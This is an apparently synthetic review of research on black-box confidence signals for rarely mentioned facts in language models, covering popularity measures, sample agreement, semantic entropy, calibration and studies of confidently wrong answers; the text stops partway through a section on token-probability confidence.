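# Black-box confidence signals on rarely mentioned facts

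## What makes a fact rare, and how confidence is read from outside

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. When it answers a factual question without a search tool, the answer comes from what it retained of those documents in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers and users look for confidence signals, which are further indications of how likely an answer is to be right. A signal is black-box if anyone can obtain it by asking the model questions, without access to its internal workings. For example, a user can repeat the question and check whether the answers agree, ask the model how sure it is, or ask it to judge its own answer.

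A model asked for Tom Hanks's profession will almost certainly give the correct answer, "actor". *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same answer for Tj Singh, who worked on the 2012 film *John Carter*. Singh works in visual effects. A user would want high confidence for Hanks and low confidence for Singh, low enough that they would check a film database. The user wants to avoid a confident error, which is a wrong answer that the signal in use rates as high-confidence. Low confidence for every obscure name would not be much better, because models get some obscure people right and the user wants to know which ones.

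### How researchers measure rarity

A fact is rare, or long-tail, if its subject, or the link between its subject and answer, seldom appears in the model's training text. Studies usually treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Nobody can count every statement of a triple in trillions of words, so each research team counts a proxy instead.

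Popularity, an outside estimate of how often people mention an entity, is the easiest thing to count. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measures it by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. The paper's test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, built by drawing triples at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitting each into a question template for one of 16 relations, such as occupation, director or country. Page views are more practical than any count that involves the answer, because a person who does not know the answer can still look them up.

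Sun and colleagues divided entities into three groups by popularity. They sorted the entities from most to least popular and added up the scores from the top. The entities that supply the first third of the total are the head, those that supply the next third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. In their example, 12 entities have a total score of 24. A has a score of 8, B has 4, C and D have 2 each, and the other eight have 1 each. The head is therefore A, the torso is B, C and D, and the tail is the remaining eight.

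The Head-to-Tail benchmark draws similar numbers of questions from each bucket, about 18,000 in all, on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. Real data are far more lopsided. When IMDb titles are ranked by users' votes, 767 make up the head and about 7.5 million, or 99.94%, make up the tail. The buckets are relative to each domain, so a much-cited scholar can be a head entity despite being much less widely known than a popular film. GPT-4 answered 59% of the questions about head entities in film but only 16% of those in academic research.

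In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran entity-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of public training data and recorded which documents mention which entity. The job took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. This co-occurrence count is a rough measure, since a document can mention both entities without stating the fact. When the team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant to it.

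*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) annotates English Wikipedia with some 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, including indirect mentions. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, "Buffalo" counts as a mention of the football team or the city depending on context, and "the team" counts as well. A plain search for names and aliases works poorly for such mentions. In the worst case, only 27% of its hits concerned the right entity, while the figure for the annotations never fell below 97%. The group then trained 12 small models, of up to 1 billion parameters, on the annotated corpus so that researchers can trace each passage about an entity to the training step that used it.

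### Rare subject, rare answer, rare link

Popularity usually describes a fact's subject, so it misses little-known connections between two well-known things. In another error from Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 was asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, and answered Balliol instead of Churchill College, Cambridge. There is plenty of text about Trinity and about Churchill, but presumably not much of it mentions them together.

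Kandpal and colleagues tested whether it matters how often a question's entity and its answer's entity appear together. Across all their questions, accuracy tracked both the number of documents mentioning the question's entity and the number mentioning the answer's entity. Among questions whose two entities co-occur in fewer than five documents, neither count tracked accuracy. They attribute this to famous entities co-occurring with more of everything, which made the single counts proxies for co-occurrence. Gottesman and colleagues, who had better data, compared page views of the subject, page views of the answer, passages that mention either one, and passages that mention both. The number of passages that mention both matched accuracy best, in their own 1-billion-parameter model and in three open models that other groups had trained on much broader text.

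Answers also vary in rarity, and a common answer can make a question about an obscure subject easy. On PopQA, models did well on questions about countries at every level of popularity, because the subject's name often suggests the country. When asked for the colour of something, they tended to say red. Mallen and colleagues regard such correct answers as guesses from surface clues rather than stored knowledge. A rare answer can have the opposite effect. In the multiple-choice tests of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the right option is often less popular than the wrong ones.

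How common the relation is seems to matter less, at least when a rare relation means one with few facts in a database. Sun and colleagues re-sorted their general-knowledge questions by this measure and found no consistent pattern across 16 models. GPT-4 did better on common relations (43% against 37%), while ChatGPT did better on rare ones (22% against 19%).

Low frequency is also only part of what people mean by obscure knowledge. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call low frequency necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and they sort such knowledge by language, culture, specialist domain and time. A public holiday may be common knowledge to millions of people but nearly absent from the English-language web. A medical or legal procedure may be routine for practitioners who rarely write it down publicly.

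### When the training data are closed

Counting co-occurrences requires the training text, which the companies behind the most widely used models generally keep private. Mallen and colleagues raised this problem about GPT-3 in 2022. Kandpal and colleagues tried to get around it by scaling up counts from a public imitation of GPT-3's data. They put the results in an appendix because they did not trust the counts enough for the main text.

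Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by co-occurrence in five public corpora and got very similar rankings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This makes it more plausible that a public corpus can serve as a proxy for a private one. But all five are mainly English text from the open web or Wikipedia. A private corpus may also hold licensed books, other languages or text that another model wrote, and the agreement among public corpora does not show how much those additions would change the ranking.

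Page views are a less direct measure, because they count readers rather than text. An actress in a new series can draw a million readers in a month while very little text about her exists. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* compared page views with the average log-probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name, which it used as a measure of how familiar the name is. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views put entities in roughly the right order but misplace many individual ones. They can reveal a trend over thousands of questions, although random error in the measure will tend to make the trend look flatter than it is. They are not accurate enough to establish that a particular fact is rare for a given model.

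The alternative is to study models whose training data are public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses counts of names and aliases in the training data of OLMo, a fully open family of models. This provides actual counts, but for models that few people use for answers.

### How accuracy falls with rarity

The classic measurements are dated, since they cover models from 2020 to 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions when the entities in the question and its answer appeared together in about ten training documents, and more than 55% when they appeared together in ten thousand. To check whether questions about rare things are simply harder, the team gave the questions to human annotators along with the relevant text. The annotators did best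 on the rare questions, so those questions are not harder to read or understand, though they may differ from common ones in other ways.

In the retraining experiment, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web corpus. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each tenfold band of co-occurrence, deleted every document that mentioned both entities of any of those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell heavily on questions that had originally had many documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, but the first model had mostly failed on those already, so the experiment had almost no room to show an effect for rare facts. The result is also limited because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, which gave the second model less training and made it slightly worse in general. The experiment is good evidence that documents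 cause knowledge of well-documented facts. Extending that conclusion to rare facts is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to overcome rarity. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy (the paper's introduction gives the figure as one quadrillion, or 10^15). The larger figure is more than five million times the size of the biggest model used to fit the trend, so it is best read as an indication of how slowly accuracy rose with size in 2022. Mallen and colleagues found an even slower rise. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

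Head-to-Tail allowed models to decline to answer by telling them to reply "unsure" if they did not know. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3% on head entities to 33.4% on the torso and 19.0% on the tail. Its wrong answers also fell, from 23.3% of head questions to 15.9% of tail questions, because it replied "unsure" or gave no answer much more often. Among the questions it attempted, however, the share of wrong answers rose from 37% to 46% from head to tail. For Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, that share rose from 65% to 86%.

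Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scores longer texts by the share of their claims that evidence supports. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on head entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on tail entities, depending on the subject area, and smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families did worse. Small open models still show the old pattern. Gottesman and colleagues report that OLMo-2-1B scored 13.9% on PopQA as a whole and 74% on the questions whose subject and answer often co-occur.

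Models are not always more accurate about popular entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks entities by the number of statements Wikidata holds about them, and measures both recall (the share of the reference facts that a model produces) and precision (the share of its statements that are right). From the least to the most popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures. How rarity affects omissions and errors therefore depends on the model, and a study that reports only recall or only precision can mislead.

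The reason models fail on rare facts may also have changed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but fails to produce when asked. On its benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Failures to produce stored facts were disproportionately common for rare facts, and letting the model reason before answering recovered a substantial part of them. A wrong answer about an obscure person therefore no longer implies that the model hasn't stored the right one. However, the percentages hold only for that benchmark, and a set of rarer facts might include many that no model has stored.

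### The three signals, and token probability

Sample agreement is how often repeated answers to the same question, drawn with some randomness, mean the same thing. With *N* answers, a simple version is the share of all pairs that match:

$$A = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ means the same as } a_j]$$

Semantic entropy uses the same samples. It groups the answers into clusters by meaning, so that "Cambridge" and "the University of Cambridge" fall together, and computes the entropy of the cluster shares $p_k$:

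$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Singh ten times, with "actor" seven times, "visual effects" twice and "producer" once. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 22 match, so the agreement *A* is 0.49, and the entropy *H* is 0.80. Ten identical answers would give an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0, even if all ten were wrong. An error that a model repeats in all or nearly all of its samples is a consistent error, and further sampling does not expose it. Some versions of semantic entropy weight the clusters by the model's internal probabilities, so only the version that counts answers, as here, is a black-box signal.

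Agreement between repeated answers also depends on how the question is asked, even when the instructions give the model no new knowledge. Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 1,200 questions again, at settings that suppress randomness, and 18% of the answers changed. Asking for brief answers cut this to 4%, and adding the option of "unsure" cut it to 1%.

Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that the model gives when asked. A typical prompt is "Answer in a few words, then give the probability from 0 to 100 that your answer is correct." The signal is that number divided by 100. Some studies ask for words such as "almost certain" and convert them to numbers, so the signal also depends on how the researcher chooses to convert them.

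Self-evaluation puts the judgement in a separate question. The user shows the model an answer and asks: "Is this answer correct? Reply yes or no." Another form comes before any answer exists: "Could you answer this question correctly?" A single yes or no is coarse, so one can ask *M* times and take the share of yeses:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of "yes" replies}}{M}$$

The "unsure" option in Head-to-Tail is closely related to these signals. It is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer, or withholding an answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. The wording of the prompt moves that threshold. Telling GPT-4 to give a best guess instead of "unsure" on the most popular film questions raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 68.8% and its error rate from 13.5% to 16.7%, so more than half of the extra answers were right.

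Many studies use none of these and rely on token probability, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an answer of *L* tokens the usual score is the average log-probability:

$$T = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid \text{question}, t_1, \ldots, t_{\ell-1})$$

Only some interfaces expose token probabilities, so they are not strictly a black-box signal. They also apply to a particular wording, so if a model splits its probability between "Florence" and "City of Florence", each wording looks less certain than the fact they both express. Results about token probability therefore can't be assumed to hold for stated confidence or sample agreement without a separate test.

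### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many answers: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch. One sorts the *N* answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

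$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, |\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b|$$

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

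Ten answers are enough to show that the two can part ways:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Three of the five answers given at 60% confidence are right, as are two of the five given at 40%, so the ECE is zero. AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, and 12 are ties that count half, so the AUROC is 15/25, or 0.60, not far above chance. A user who discarded the answers at 40% would lose two right answers and keep two wrong ones.

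The opposite failure is perfect ranking with poor calibration. A model that gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but with five of each and a separate bin for each value, its ECE is 0.475. This failure is easier to repair, because a user who knows whether some of the answers were right can learn that 90% from this model means "wrong".

Both measures can mislead when a test mixes rare facts with common ones. ECE over the whole mixture can be low because overconfidence on one group and underconfidence on the other cancel out. AUROC can be high even when the signal only separates famous people from obscure ones. For example, if a model correctly answers nine of ten questions about famous people and two of ten about obscure people, a signal of 90% for every famous name and 20% for every obscure one gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.85,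 which most papers would report as a good result. Yet the same signal could have been produced from page views alone, and it does not distinguish the two right answers about obscure people from the eight wrong ones.

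## The view that uncertainty rises as knowledge runs out

The hopeful view is that agreement among a model's sampled answers depends on what the model has retained about the particular fact, not on how famous the subject is. On this view, a model repeats an answer it has retained, but when it has retained none, it guesses, and its guesses vary from sample to sample. Sample agreement would then provide information that page views don't, unlike a signal that only separates famous names from obscure ones.

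### How missing knowledge scatters the answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

Suppose a user asks a model ten times what year Albert Einstein was born, and ten times what year a little-known Norwegian organist (invented for this example) was born. The training text gives Einstein's birth year, 1879, many times, so the model puts nearly all the probability on it. The model has retained only that the organist worked in the late nineteenth century, which leaves a few decades of plausible birth years.

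| | Einstein | The organist |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 1879 (ten times) | 1848, 1851, 1851, 1853, 1856, 1856, 1859, 1862, 1867, 1871 |
| Share of the most common answer | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Agreement *A* | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy *H* | 0 | 2.03 |

The user doesn't need to know the correct year to see that the model is guessing the organist's, because the ten answers differ. If the model had retained the year from a biographical dictionary, the answers would match, even though the organist would be no more famous.

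Agreement between guesses also depends on how many answers are plausible. Two answers from a model that guesses evenly among 25 years match 4% of the time, compared with half the time if it guesses evenly between two political parties. The same level of agreement can therefore mean ignorance on one kind of question and partial knowledge on another. Small samples also inflate the share of the most common answer. With 25 equally likely years, at least two of ten answers match 88% of the time, so the most common answer will usually have a share of 0.2 or more when its true probability is 0.04. The pairwise measure *A* does not have this bias.

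This view assumes that the probability spreads across different answers when the model has none stored. But the model could instead fall back on a popular answer every time, or its post-training could have concentrated the probability on one guess.

### The founding evidence, 2022 to 2024

The best-known early evidence comes from a study of self-evaluation, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which mainly used base models of up to 52 billion parameters from Anthropic, which develops Claude. A model answered questions and then judged each of its answers true or false. The score was the probability of the reply "true", which is a token probability and not a black-box signal. On trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general, and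 larger models mostly did better.

Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50% and carried little information, but twenty examples made them reasonably calibrated. Scores on short answers also improved when the prompt listed five answers that the model had sampled for the same question. For a question about the third president of the United States, the list might contain Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington, and the model would then judge "Monroe". Because the list shows how much the sampled answers vary, part of the improvement may have come from sample agreement.

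When the team replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model avoided the new option. It is evidently easier for a model to weigh several candidates against each other than to reject them all. This matters for unknown facts because every candidate the model produces may be wrong.

The team also trained models to predict, before giving any answer, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and used the share of right ones as the training target. The prediction came from an extra output that they attached to the model, which an outside user could not obtain. It was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but it carried over unevenly to other tasks, as the AUROC values for the largest model show:

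| Task | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On the last-word task, the predictor trained on trivia gave uniformly low scores, whether or not the model could do the task. The team also tried having the model state its chance of success as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early trials and dropped the method, so the paper is weak evidence about stated confidence.

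A predictor of this kind may have achieved its good results by learning which questions are hard for any model. For rare facts, that would make it a compute-intensive substitute for page views. Kadavath and colleagues partly addressed this objection by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, so the predictor does learn something about the particular model. But the effect was small, and the team did not sort any of its questions by rarity.

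Two later methods rely on sampling. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), compares a response with further samples from the same prompt and treats statements the samples don't support as suspect, without using an outside source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the entropy across the groups for the same purpose in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*.

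Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, tested both methods on Qwen3-14B, a recent open model with 14 billion parameters, using ten samples per prompt. SelfCheckGPT identified unreliable responses with an AUROC of 0.91 and semantic entropy with 0.81, against 0.64 for stated confidence and 0.55 for self-evaluation by token probability. The comparison favours the sampling methods, because the team defined "unreliable" by how much a model's samples contradict each other. When humans judged individual claims, SelfCheckGPT's advantage over stated confidence was much smaller. Discarding the 20% of claims that SelfCheckGPT rated worst lowered the error rate from 18.6% to 16.1%, compared with 16.4% for stated confidence. Both methods gave one score to a whole response, so they could not separate its right claims from its wrong ones.

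This test did not reproduce the 2022 self-evaluation result. Qwen3-14B judged 93.8% of claims to be true, so its judgments gave almost no basis for ranking them. Both the model and the prompts differ from those used in 2022, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the different result.

### Why predicting text might calibrate meanings

Scatter among a model's sampled answers is useful only if it is about the right size. If the samples agree 70% of the time on facts the model gets right 20% of the time, they scatter far too little. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect roughly the right amount of scatter from base models.

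They draw 50 answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence in that group's answer. A model is semantically calibrated if these shares match how often the answers are right. Training rewards a base model only for giving high probability to the text that comes next, not for semantic calibration. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability.

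Take all the questions on which the largest group has a share *c*, and let *a* be the fraction on which its answer is right. The part of the average loss that depends on *c* is

$$\text{loss}(c) = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

and it is lowest when *c* equals *a*. In the paper's example, a model has 70% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Moving probability away from its favourite answers until they hold 60% would lower the loss, here from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. The saving is much larger for a severe confident error. With 90% confidence and 20% accuracy the loss is 1.86, and correcting the confidence to 20% would bring it down to 0.50. Overconfidence about rare facts is thus an expensive mistake for a model in this kind of training.

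Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence in its favourite answers would lower the loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that training finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has settled on "Paris" or "The capital is Paris". This is easy if the model can already predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it does not know which answer is right.

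The team tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers directly from the question. On school mathematics problems, models for which the add-on succeeded were also better calibrated. The more than 650 main experiments covered models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. One of the four test sets was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions its makers chose because OpenAI's earlier models did poorly on them. Evidently, a model can have little of the relevant knowledge and still show appropriately low agreement.

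The theory does not give this assurance for every model or question. It covers base models and those post-trained on example answers, but not those post-trained on preferences or rewards, as most assistants are. It also does not apply when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the model then cannot predict its answer from the question. In the experiments, base models that reasoned became poorly calibrated on mathematics, where they were underconfident. The questions must also resemble the training text, so the team would not expect calibration on a set of questions about common misconceptions, where popular text favours the wrong answer.

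It is unclear whether rare facts meet that last requirement, because the paper does not break down its results by popularity. The theory requires the tested questions to make up a reasonably large part of the training data. Obscure entities as a group probably do. The tail in Head-to-Tail accounts for a third of all popularity by construction, so if the amount of text follows popularity even loosely, a general habit of overconfidence about them would add a lot to a base model's loss. But a single small field or language supplies so little text that even severe overconfidence there would barely change the total loss, so training would do little to correct it.

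### What recent measurements by popularity show

The most direct figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had Qwen3-14B write biographies of 2,000 people. About 30% were head entities, with more than 100,000 Wikipedia page views a month, and another 30% were tail entities, with fewer than 10,000. The team generated one main biography per person at temperature 0 and 20 further samples at temperature 1. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, split the main biography into single claims and judged whether each sample supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The uncertainty of a claim is then

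$$u = \frac{\text{samples that contradict it}}{\text{samples that support it} + \text{samples that contradict it}}$$

so a claim that six samples support, nine contradict and five leave out has an uncertainty of 9/15, or 0.6. In the training data, the average was 0.16 for head entities and 0.48 for tail entities. When another sample took a position on a claim about an obscure person, it contradicted the claim almost half the time.

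That is a threefold rise in disagreement, measured from the model's text alone, and it fits the view. It may be an underestimate, because the team dropped claims that no other sample supported or contradicted, such as an invented prize that appears only in the main biography. But the paper does not report how often the claims about each group were true, so the figures don't show whether disagreement rose as much as error did.

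For claims of all kinds, the team did compare uncertainty with the truth. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims, drawn from question answering as well as biographies, against outside references:

| Uncertainty *u* | Claims | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% |

The error rate rises steadily with disagreement, and the two roughly match, which is better than one might expect from an assistant model. The weakness is in the top row, where the error rate is low but there are so many claims that they account for about a quarter of all the errors the annotators found. For each of those errors, fewer than a fifth of the samples that took a position contradicted it. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to consistent errors.

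SpanUQ, the detector that gives the paper its name, is a small network that reads the model's internal states, so it is not a black-box signal. The team trained it to predict *u* without drawing any samples. Its AUROC was 0.953 on head entities and 0.937 on tail entities, which shows that the internal states carry information about how much the samples will disagree, even for obscure people. But the test set was designed to have similar average uncertainty in both groups, and the target was disagreement rather than truth, so these figures do not show that the detector spots false claims about obscure people almost as well as false claims about famous ones. The result is close to the condition that semantic calibration requires, but the theory needs the information to be present before the first word, and the detector reads the states after the model has written its text.

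*Beyond Questions* offers another kind of evidence, on whether models withhold claims they are unsure of when they know little. GPT-5.4's recall was lower on the least popular entities than on the most popular, but its precision was 0.07 higher, so it apparently left out more of what it was unsure of. DeepSeek V3.2 apparently did not, since its precision fell from 0.48 on the most popular entities to 0.37 on the least popular.

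The prompt encouraged this restraint by telling the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject and suggesting 50 to 100 facts for a very popular subject but only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. A model that follows this advice lists only its safest facts about obscure subjects, which is enough to raise its precision there. GPT-5.4's advantage of 0.07 is also small, little more than twice its standard error with 500 statements checked per group.

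Other experiments in the same paper show how much this behaviour varies. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of 100 entities that do not exist, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, for 91. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 real entities when it was set to reason briefly, but for only 15 when it was set to reason at length. With longer reasoning, its recall rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 71% to 54%. How much a model holds back therefore depends on its settings as well as its knowledge. Selective answering of this kind gives the user no confidence score for the statements that remain. The reference texts did not support about three in ten of GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular entities (a precision of 0.69), and nothing marked which ones.

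### What the view predicts

The view can be turned into a prediction about sample agreement, though not about stated confidence, which semantic calibration does not cover. Suppose a model gives probability $p_k$ to answer *k*, and that answers with a given probability are right that fraction of the time. A sampled answer is *k* with probability $p_k$ and is then right with probability $p_k$, while two samples are both *k* with probability $p_k \times p_k$. Adding up over all answers gives the same sum in both cases:

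$$P(\text{one sample is right}) = \sum_k p_k^2 = P(\text{two samples agree})$$

For a model that guesses evenly among 25 possible birth years, one of which is right, both probabilities are 4%.

The equality also holds on average for any group of questions on which the model is calibrated. Agreement may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones within the group, because the model may have the same chance of being right on every rare fact. But across groups sorted by popularity, agreement should fall about as fast as accuracy. If accuracy drops from 80% on common facts to 30% on rare ones, agreement should drop from about 0.8 to about 0.3. If it drops only to 0.6, the model is repeating many of its wrong answers.

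## The view that confidence follows familiar answers

A model that lacks a fact may fall back on an answer that is common in its training text, either overall or near mentions of the question's subject. If it gives that same answer every time, its samples agree just as they would if it had stored the fact. Its confidence would then depend on how familiar the answer is, and it would be confidently wrong when the true answer is less familiar.

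GPT-4's answer that Tj Singh is an actor looks like an error of this kind. Text about films presumably names actors far more often than visual effects artists, so "actor" is a reasonable guess for an unknown name in the credits.

### A guess with a favourite

Suppose a user asks where an obscure basketball player was born. The model has retained nothing about him, but it has a prior, a general expectation about where players come from. In this invented example, the prior gives Chicago a probability of 0.6, Houston 0.2, Detroit 0.1 and Atlanta 0.1. At temperature 1, the probability that two samples agree is

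$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42$$

This is about ten times the agreement on the Norwegian organist's birth year, although the model has no more information about the player than about the organist.

An application may run the model at a lower temperature to make its answers steadier. If each city is a single token, a temperature of $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

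Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Chicago rises to 0.86, Houston falls to 0.10 and the other two fall to 0.02 each, so agreement rises to about three-quarters even though the model contains no new information about the player.

Whether the prior is calibrated depends on where such players come from. If 60% of the obscure players users ask about were born in Chicago, 20% in Houston and 10% in each of the other two cities, the prior matches the facts. But the model may have learned its prior from text about famous players. The prior would be miscalibrated if, for example, only 20% of the obscure players came from Chicago, 20% from Houston, 10% from each of the other two cities, and 40% from towns the model never names.

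| Temperature | Agreement | Accuracy if birthplaces match the prior | Accuracy if only 20% come from Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A model that falls back on a popular answer can therefore still be well calibrated, as long as the temperature is 1 and the questions resemble the text that shaped its prior. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated under much the same conditions. Even then, agreement does not separate right answers from wrong ones, because the model gives Chicago the same 0.6 for every player it knows nothing about.

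Agreement between samples is most likely to mislead on questions with few plausible answers, one of which is much more common than the others. If a model guesses evenly among 25 birth years, agreement is 4%, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 doesn't change it. If the model has two candidate occupations with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, agreement is 82% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 98%, and ten samples are all identical 88% of the time.

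Falling back on a familiar answer is often right, which makes the habit harder to notice. If nine in ten of the obscure people in a film database were actors and the model answered "actor" every time, a user who checked a few answers would probably find them correct and start to trust the confidence signal. The errors would all fall on the exceptions, and the model would repeat them from sample to sample.

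### Which wrong answers models give

If models fall back on familiar answers, their wrong answers should be more popular than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* on six models released before 2025: the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They asked who directed each of 10,964 films, who performed each of 2,157 songs and where each of 13,309 basketball players was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and the co-occurrence of two entities by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

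They summarise the result as about 40% to 70% of wrong answers being more popular than the truth. The full results for the open models range a little wider, from 44% to 64% for films and songs and from 69% to 79% for birthplaces. As a baseline, if a model picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to other questions, about half of them would be more popular than the truth. The share would be higher on questions that models get wrong, because the true answers to those questions tend to be less popular than average. The film and song results are therefore weak evidence of a pull towards popular answers, while the birthplace results are more convincing.

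ChatGPT's errors show how much the pattern varies between subjects:

| | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong answers | 828 | 436 | 8,667 |
| Median popularity of the true answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of ChatGPT's answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers among the wrong ones | 79% | 82% | 13% |

The birthplaces fit the view well. ChatGPT's typical wrong city has articles in 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct city, and the same wrong cities recur. The film directors contradict the view, because ChatGPT's wrong directors are much less popular than the right ones.

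The 13% is less striking than it looks beside the other two percentages, because the share of distinct answers tends to fall as the number of answers grows, and ChatGPT gave ten to twenty times as many wrong birthplaces as wrong directors or performers. The 13% still amounts to about 1,150 different places, each of which ChatGPT named seven or eight times on average. Many players do come from the same few cities, so the fair comparison would be with the number of distinct true birthplaces, which the paper does not give.

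A model might also fall back on an answer that it associates with the subject, such as a film's producer instead of its director, but this kind of error seems less common. Among the open models' wrong answers about films and songs, only 4.5% to 16% appeared with the film or song in more Wikipedia articles than the true answer did. The typical wrong answer appeared with it in one article or none. For birthplaces the share was 33% to 47%, but few articles mention both a player and a birthplace, so one or two articles can determine which answer appears more often.

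### What goes with confidence in a wrong answer

Ni and colleagues measured confidence by token probability, not a black-box signal. By this measure, the models were far too confident about birthplaces. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, got 8% of them right but had an average confidence of 0.80. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 1, the wrong answers would still average 0.78.

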